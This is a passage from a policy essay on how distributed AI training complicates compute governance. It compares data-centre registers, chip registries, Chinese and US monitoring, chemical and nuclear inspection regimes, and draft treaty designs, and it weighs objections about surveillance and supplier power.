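Fair Observer adds that a scattered network can use machines people already own and electricity that would otherwise be wasted, without waiting for a power company to connect a huge site.

Access is not yet very wide. Anyone could join Covenant-72B without permission, but a server with eight B200s is beyond the means of most households and many university departments. Pluralis comes closer to wide access by using gaming computers, though its model is much smaller. The largest companies can also adopt any technique that works, and DiLoCo came from Google. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead.

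The more realistic gain may be free models some way behind the best commercial ones. Covenant AI has published its model Covenant-72B for anyone to download. This helps researchers who cannot afford to train their own, but it also means nobody can withdraw the model if it later proves dangerous.

### What becomes harder to oversee

A register of large data centres is less useful if developers can do the same work at many small ones. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from modelling that training runs above current legal compute thresholds could be spread over sites too small to require registration under any proposal. The model extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the conclusion supports changing the rules in advance more than it shows that developers can already do this routinely.

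Training across many sites matters most for large general-purpose models. Smaller weapons-relevant jobs can already run at one modest site, so the people who run them do not need to split them up.

Stopping a run also becomes harder. In a conventional run, the authority can order the operator to switch off the cluster. A Decoupled DiLoCo run would continue if one site shut down, because it was designed to tolerate hardware failures. But Google's version still has a central synchroniser and is controlled by one company, so a court order to that company would work as well as before.

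Kryś and colleagues explain that most training networks are centralised, either because a single server combines the changes or because an organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. A fully decentralised run might have no such server or organisation, but nobody had built a network like that when they wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B went further than most by letting strangers join and leave freely. It still relied on a validator, a program that scored each contribution and chose which ones to use, and on storage from one company, Cloudflare. An authority that wanted to stop the run could have started with the validator or Cloudflare.

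Switching off the network would still leave copies of the model, because each participant in a DiLoCo run holds a complete one, up to date as of the latest exchange. If an authority intervened when training was 90% finished, up to 20 groups could each have a nearly finished model. Pluralis's method is safer in this respect because a single contributor has only part of the model.

Training across many sites does not reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes where the chips can be, and Epoch estimates that a developer with many sites needs more chips than one with a single data centre. Export controls and limits on chip supply therefore keep much of their effect. Kryś and colleagues suggest that such controls could focus more on memory speed and the links inside each server, since DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites but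 not within them.

### Adding up linked sites

The most direct response is to apply a threshold to all the sites working on one model as a group. The US remote-access rule already counts data centres together if they share work as one system.

It is easy to tell that separate sites work together when companies build a special connection between them. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, announced in a July press release that it had joined two of WhiteFiber's clusters, 52 miles (84 km) apart, so that they work as one. The link carries 111 terabits a second, more than 20,000 times as much as the connections in Google's four-region test. Building such a link involves contracts and equipment orders, and an inspector who knew about it would have good reason to add the two sites' computing power together.

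The law could better define sites as "linked" by whether they contribute to the same model than by how they are connected. Requiring a dedicated cable would leave out the training runs over the internet that DiLoCo made possible, while accepting any internet connection would add together nearly all the data centres in the world.

Under that test, the duty to report should fall on someone who knows about all the sites. Suppose a law requires registration at 1,000 H100-equivalents, and six universities with 300 each jointly train one model. None of them would have to register, although together they have 1,800. If the law made the coordinating university report for all six, the authority would receive one report covering the whole project. In a decentralised run, the law could place this duty on whoever operates the validator or publishes the finished model, provided the authority can enforce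 the law against them.

Checking the reports is difficult. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but accepts that a competent adversary might evade this. Rahman is more pessimistic and recommends against it. He also rejects limits on connection speed, which would burden everyone else far more than the few people they are meant to stop. Where the sites are rented, a better check is to pool customer records, which would also help to detect compute structuring.

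### Memory and smaller thresholds

Existing and proposed registration rules measure a cluster by its speed. Rahman recommends measuring its memory too. A site that trains a complete copy of a model must store the parameters and several other numbers for each parameter, so its memory limits the size of the model. Some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed, so a cluster of them can fall below a speed threshold and still hold a large model.

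The lowest registration threshold Rahman discusses is 16 H100-equivalents, from a proposed international agreement. He would require registration for any cluster that exceeds either that threshold or 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. By his calculation, the largest model an unregistered site could train would be less than half as big under this rule. A developer could still divide a bigger model among several sites, but that would require more sites and make training less efficient.

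Rahman expects the burden on others to be low because research workstations and servers with eight H100s would remain below the limits. This is true of older equipment, but a newer server with eight B200s has about 1,500 gigabytes of memory and the speed of about 18 H100s, so it exceeds both limits by itself. Every regular contributor to Covenant-72B would have had to register. Rahman also says in one place that registration would apply from 4,000 gigabytes, three times the recommended figure, so the number of affected owners is uncertain.

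The memory limit covers only the fast memory in data-centre chips, so it would not apply to gaming cards like some of those used in the Pluralis run. Extending it to gaming cards would also cover film studios and a great many private individuals.

Barnett regards a memory limit as the first thing to try. If it proved insufficient, governments could lower the registration size further, at the price of more difficult and more intrusive tracking. A rough calculation shows how quickly the number of sites could rise. At the end of 2025, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents belonged to owners other than the five hyperscalers. If all of that capacity were in clusters exactly at the threshold, the register would have this many entries:

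| Registration size in H100-equivalents | Equipment, in servers with eight H100s | Largest possible number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 580 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 5,800 |
| 100 | About 13 | 58,000 |
| 16 | 2 | 362,500 |

The true numbers would be much lower, since most of these chips are in bigger clusters. But an authority that could visit 500 sites a year could get to every site in the first row within 14 months, and might need centuries for the last row. At the smallest size, the register would depend almost entirely on owners' honesty. It would also include many hospitals, small firms and university departments whose work doesn't interest the authority.

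Barnett's plan for governments that want to be able to halt AI development would restrict research that advances distributed training. Restricting it would be hard to justify for a narrower purpose such as weapons control, because companies do this research for ordinary reasons, including coping with power shortages and broken chips, and the basic methods are already public.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

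A chip registry doesn't need a size threshold for sites. If the authority knows who holds each chip, a developer's 1,000 chips appear in its records whether they are at one site or spread across 50. Training across many sites also takes more chips for the same result, so a developer would have more purchases to explain. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private groups and moderately effective against states, with a low burden on everyone else.

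The registry would show who has chips, but not whether they are working together. The entries for fifty owners with 20 chips each would look the same whether they were training one model or running 50 unrelated businesses. The authority would still need customer records, an informant or an admission by the coordinator to connect them. An inspection at one site might also reveal the others, although Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time because the run could survive the loss of one.

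The registry also misses chips sold before it began, and the new methods keep those chips useful for longer. In conventional training, fast chips have to wait for slow ones, so developers prefer to use a single type. Google's researchers trained one model on two generations of the company's chips with no loss of quality, even though the slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest. A developer could therefore combine old, unregistered chips with new, registered ones, and an authority that counted only registered chips would underestimate the size of the training run.

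## One authority or many

Linking chip records to customer records requires legal power over every owner and cloud company involved, and no single body has that power. Even within one country, the office that approves a data centre is rarely the one that can ask who uses it.

### China's provinces and cities

China's central government is powerful, yet it has struggled to keep track of what local governments build. A national programme to put data centres in the west, where energy is cheap, set off a construction boom in 2022. According to Reuters (2025), local governments backed thousands of centres, often with little regard for demand. State investment rose about tenfold in a year, to 24.7 billion yuan in 2024. Four sources estimated that the centres used only 20% to 30% of their capacity. In 2025 the state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, began a nationwide assessment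 and barred local governments from joining small projects.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had licensed at least 7,000 centres by then. It also runs a national online register, which city offices order companies to fill in. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) gave operators one week to register every centre with more than 100 standard racks. A standard rack draws 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold was 250 kilowatts, enough for about 170 H100s and the equipment around them. The threshold in Singapore's new data-centre law is much higher, at 3 megawatts.

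Later in 2025 the ministry, the state planner and the National Data Administration ordered a fuller count. Shanghai's notice for the count asked companies how many chips they had, what share of them was Chinese-made, how full their racks were, and what else they were building or planning. It made each company responsible for the accuracy of its figures. The items it lists do not include customers or jobs.

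Beijing is now moving to automatic reporting. A ministry notice of January 2026 called for automated monitoring of all 31 provincial-level regions and the main computing companies by the end of the year, according to Li (2026). In February the ministry announced a network of platforms, with one national node above many regional and industry nodes. The regional nodes register identification codes for computing resources and monitor their data. Cities keep a role. Under Shanghai's March 2026 notice, local officials screen applicants to run an industry node, and the ministry makes the final choice. By September the ministry said it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

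It is unclear how complete this monitoring is. The National Data Administration's own platform monitors 1,129 facilities, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is far fewer than the 7,000 licensed centres, though the two agencies may define a centre differently. The platform can direct jobs to only about 7% of the country's AI capacity.

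China's official total is close to outside estimates. It was 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, while Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 2 million, including smuggled chips. Buying smuggled chips is legal in China, so their owners have little reason to hide them from the government. China's register may therefore be the best record of smuggled chips anywhere, but no foreign authority can read it.

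### Land, electricity and use

Officials who control land and electricity can stop a data centre from opening. They usually learn very little about what it does afterwards.

| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to build | Local governments, within the state planner's limits | Cities and counties |
| Electricity and pollution | Provincial and city offices | State utility commissions; state or county air regulators |
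| Number and type of chips | Central registers, filled in through city offices | No general register |
| Customers | Platforms that sell computing time, for the capacity they sell | Cloud companies, mostly with no duty to report |
| Purpose of the work | Mainly the customer | Mainly the customer |

Inner Mongolia shows how much influence a region can have over where computing sites are located. Electricity for computing costs about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour there, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai, and the region has about a seventh of the country's AI capacity, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. A regional government could refuse to supply a site with power, but it would need a different kind of authority to ask a tenant in Shanghai what it was running on the machines.

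Energy inspectors have the same limitation. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization sends them to computing sites with at least 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts, to check electricity use (*上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知*, 2026). A city's computing capacity can also be outside its borders. Chongqing's June 2026 plan supports a computing base in Xinjiang, where Chongqing's officials have contracts but no jurisdiction.

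The Chinese bodies best placed to learn how computing power is used are those that sell computing time. The national service platform has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The operator of such a marketplace can see which customer rented which machines. But the ministry's interconnection plan covers "public" computing power, which customers can rent, and Shanghai's data bureau requires reports from the suppliers that join its platform. A private cluster belonging to a company or a weapons laboratory could remain outside the marketplace.

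Monitoring can also produce precise figures that do not show what computing power is used for. The ministry puts the average utilisation of China's computing facilities at 71.4%, according to Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths*. That figure is useful for deciding whether to build more facilities, but the chips could be running any kind of work.

In the United States, no level of government has even a general count of chips. The federal government controls exports and the foreign customers of data centres abroad. States regulate electricity companies, and a few, such as California, also regulate AI developers. Cities and counties decide where companies may build data centres. The county health department issues the air permits for Colossus 1 in Memphis, so it had reason to count the gas turbines there but not to know that Anthropic had rented all the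 chips.

Congress could create a national register, but the Constitution bars it from ordering state officials to run a federal programme. A federal agency would have to collect the information itself or pay states to help. The Constitution also generally requires inspectors to get a warrant if an owner refuses them entry.

American law already provides for inspections of privately owned chemical plants. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. The law provides for warrants and lets the President refuse an inspection that threatens national security. Scher and colleagues add that the government could force owners to move their chips to monitored sites if it compensated them.

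### How chemical inspectors choose factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, is the closest working example of international inspection of thousands of private sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors but relies on each government to gather information from companies. The British authorities, for example, collect data from industry, universities and government bodies, and must declare each year's activities within 90 days of the year's end, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

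The convention sorts sites by the risk their chemicals pose. A site in the broadest class must declare itself if it made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. OPCW (2025) gives the numbers of sites and inspections for 2024:

| Class of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years to visit every site at that rate |
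|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and others with few peaceful uses | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2: dangerous chemicals with limited commercial use | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3: dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other organic chemicals above the threshold | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

The OPCW chooses sites in the last two classes partly at random, so a company cannot be sure it will avoid a visit. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year in those two classes. An average visit took 11 inspector-days. None of the 200 inspections left an unresolved question about compliance that inspectors classed as an "uncertainty". However, 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led to requests for more information in the site's declaration. Inspectors took and analysed samples at only six sites.

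The system could cope with the number of medium-sized computing clusters on a register. If clusters had to be registered from 1,000 H100-equivalents upwards, 200 inspections a year would cover every site outside the five hyperscalers in at most 29 years. Lowering the threshold to 16 could stretch a full round to 1,800 years. Like the OPCW, a compute agency would need to visit the riskiest sites far more often than the rest.

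Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare transfers of listed chemicals, and the OPCW compares the sender's report with the receiver's. For 2023, the reports matched for 28 of the 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, but 567 (70%) of the 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals had discrepancies. Late or careless paperwork can cause these, so they don't show that 567 shipments were diverted. But they suggest that a registry of millions of chips would produce far more mismatches than anyone could investigate, unless companies reported sales automatically and in the same format.

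### Challenge inspections and nuclear safeguards

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention go only to declared sites, but any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. However, the accused state can protect secrets unrelated to the convention, and the treaty explicitly allows it to cover computers and log them off, so an inspection of a data centre under that rule could achieve almost nothing.

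No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024. A government that accuses another and finds nothing is embarrassed, and may face a similar request in return. Challenge inspections may still discourage cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

Nuclear safeguards work more like an audit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Its inspectors check that a site's opening stock of nuclear material, plus what it received, minus what it shipped, equals what is there now. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol must also admit inspectors to a wider range of places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if the inspectors are already at the site.

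The same calculation would work for chips, because a registry could record how many each site should have. But much of the rest of the comparison fails. A reactor stays where it is, whereas 1,000 H100s fit into 125 servers, which a few lorries could move overnight. Nuclear material leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth long afterwards, and chemical plants leave residues. A chip that has finished a weapons simulation may hold no trace of it, and the operator can start a permitted job within seconds. Inspectors who give even two hours' notice would therefore arrive too late to catch a forbidden job, though they may still be in time to count the chips.

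To learn what chips do between visits, inspectors would need a continuous record that an operator could not secretly alter. Ansari argues that the devices keeping this record need only show evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's equipment does, and need not be impossible to break into. Ansari also finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature.

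Nuclear inspectors depend on governments to respond when a state refuses them. In 1993 North Korea turned down a special inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA could report this to the UN Security Council but could not force its way in.

### Designs for sharing authority over compute

There are several ways to share the work among states and companies:

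| Design | Who joins | Who inspects | What triggers action | What happens when a member defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a low registration size | Ideally every state, led by the United States and China | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | An undeclared cluster or a banned training run | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other means of disrupting the work |
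| Supplier club | States that control chips, memory or chipmaking equipment | Their officials, or the companies that sell the chips | Missing chips or a refused visit | Other suppliers withhold what it needs |
| Mutual recognition of licences | States whose regulators meet a common standard | Each state at home, with audits by the others | An audit that finds a weak regulator | Others stop accepting its licences |
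| Industry standard | Chip sellers, cloud companies and lenders | Private auditors | A failed audit | The company loses its certificate and perhaps its contracts |

#### A treaty

Scher and colleagues want to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on computing, with principles from the nuclear and chemical treaties. The 2025 draft is much more detailed:

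1. Within 120 days, each state moves every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, and submits a register with the location, type, quantity and available serial numbers of the chips.
2. It updates the register at least every 90 days. It also gives 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body must approve the move.
3. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. Those between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
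4. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. At full speed they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which makes a forbidden run on a single undeclared cluster impractically slow. (The draft limits memory too.)

The draft would largely end dispersed ownership. States would be barred from keeping chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and they would have to consolidate further if the technical body asked. A university with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to move them to a declared site. This would make inspection much easier, but it would also subject many ordinary researchers to a system designed for a danger they do not pose.

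The draft treaty's rules for challenge inspections look weaker than those in the chemical convention. The executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve these inspections, and the council's proactive decisions require consensus. Read on its own, this article would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly compensates by leaving both countries free to gather evidence with their own satellites and intelligence agencies.

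Barnett expects that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a few states that refused to comply, but this might not be enough if those states had many chips. Governments that expected a treaty might also stockpile chips beforehand, or exclude their military data centres from it, even though those sites matter most for weapons-relevant work. Even an honest government would then have trouble proving to its rivals that it was hiding nothing.

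#### A supplier club

A smaller group could start sooner. Ansari describes proposals by the researcher Haydn Belfield for an international agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield sees the American export controls as the beginnings of such a regime. Another model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments agree to attach safeguards to their nuclear exports. Chip suppliers could likewise sell only to countries that kept a registry and admitted inspectors.

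Clubs often fail because one member sells what another has refused to sell, as the Wassenaar Arrangement allowed with supercomputers. The best AI chips are less vulnerable to this for now, because making them takes companies in several countries and no member could easily supply them alone. China is the main exception. As Huawei and its Chinese rivals improve, a country that loses its place in the club will be able to buy from them instead. The club would also have little power over a country that already had all the chips it needed.

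#### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition would leave each government in charge at home. If Poland licensed its cloud companies, checked their customers and counted their chips to a standard that the United States accepted, a Polish company could buy American chips without a separate American investigation. Malaysia's planned declarations could serve the same purpose.

Aviation works in a similar way. Countries accept one another's certificates for aircraft and pilots, and the United States reviews foreign aviation regulators. If it finds that a country's regulator falls below the international standard, that country's airlines cannot add routes to the United States.

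National licensing with mutual recognition suits dispersed ownership well, because a Polish official, for example, can enter a data centre in Poland and read its records in Polish. Its weakness is that a government could attract data centres by licensing them too easily. Other members could withdraw recognition, but they would first have to notice the lax licensing, and a country that buys many chips would be hard to punish. The design also does nothing about a government's own weapons programme, since the government would be inspecting itself.

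#### Industry standards

Companies could adopt common rules faster than governments can sign a treaty. Nvidia already sets its own conditions for cloud companies. Under a wider standard, independent auditors could check customer records, and lenders and insurers could require a certificate. This could work well for companies that need new chips or foreign investors, such as DayOne, the landlord that cut ties with Megaspeed's subsidiary.

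Under industry standards, the operator usually pays the auditor, and the auditor cannot seize records or prosecute an operator for lying. A company that leaves the certification scheme loses only its certificate, and a state laboratory never has to join. Industry standards are therefore more useful for producing consistent records than for enforcing the rules.

### Objections

#### All computing is connected

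Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to governing AI as a separate technology. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he adds that large machine-learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same public concerns. If AI is simply what distributed computing does, its regulation has no clear limit. Mueller warns that many proposals would therefore be unworkable or would centralise power to an extraordinary degree.

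The objection is weaker against controls on large clusters. A rule for clusters of 1,000 data-centre chips does not have to define AI, and it does not affect phones, home computers or most offices. Governments also routinely regulate only part of a connected system. For example, they regulate large bank transfers without controlling every purchase.

This objection has much more force against low thresholds. At the low end of Barnett's range, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI ability threefold each year. Even at that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this trend, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They propose restricting research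 that makes AI more capable. This would avoid the need to control every computer, but it would limit some of what scientists may study, which supports Mueller's point about how far such rules can spread. The problem is worse for weapons-relevant work, because some of it can already be done on very small clusters.

#### Power and surveillance

If one office knew who held and who rented every chip, a government could misuse its records, for example to find a newspaper's computers or cut off an opposition party's cloud account. China's marketplace shows how easily one platform can both allocate computing power and monitor it, although nothing in these plans suggests that Beijing built it for political control.

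Scher and colleagues acknowledge that others could abuse their system, but consider uncontrolled AI development a greater threat to freedom. Without a treaty, they argue, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest limiting the risk of abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control.

This answer depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is and how much power it would bring. It does little to justify the same surveillance to find a few weapons projects. A system with that narrower purpose should keep chip records separate from customer records and require specific suspicion before anyone combines them. This would slow investigations, and investigators would miss some cases that a single database might reveal.

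#### Rules made by the suppliers

Smaller states can fairly complain that the countries that supply the chips also write the rules. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body's decisions. They could invite other members to their discussions, but those members could not vote. States outside the treaty could not have the restricted chips. A supplier club would be even more one-sided, since most of the world would have to follow conditions it had no part in setting.

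Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects who has power over AI today, that it could admit more members later, and that a small council can act quickly. Members would also gain security and access to AI infrastructure. Reliable access under known rules could be an improvement for a country like Malaysia, even without a vote.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers smaller states better terms. It applies the same rules to every member, and the OPCW ran 97 training and support activities for 2,765 experts in 2024. Equal treatment also helps inspectors. They depend on local officials to find small sites and explain unfamiliar records, and a government that sees the rules as imposed by other states has little reason to look hard for violations.
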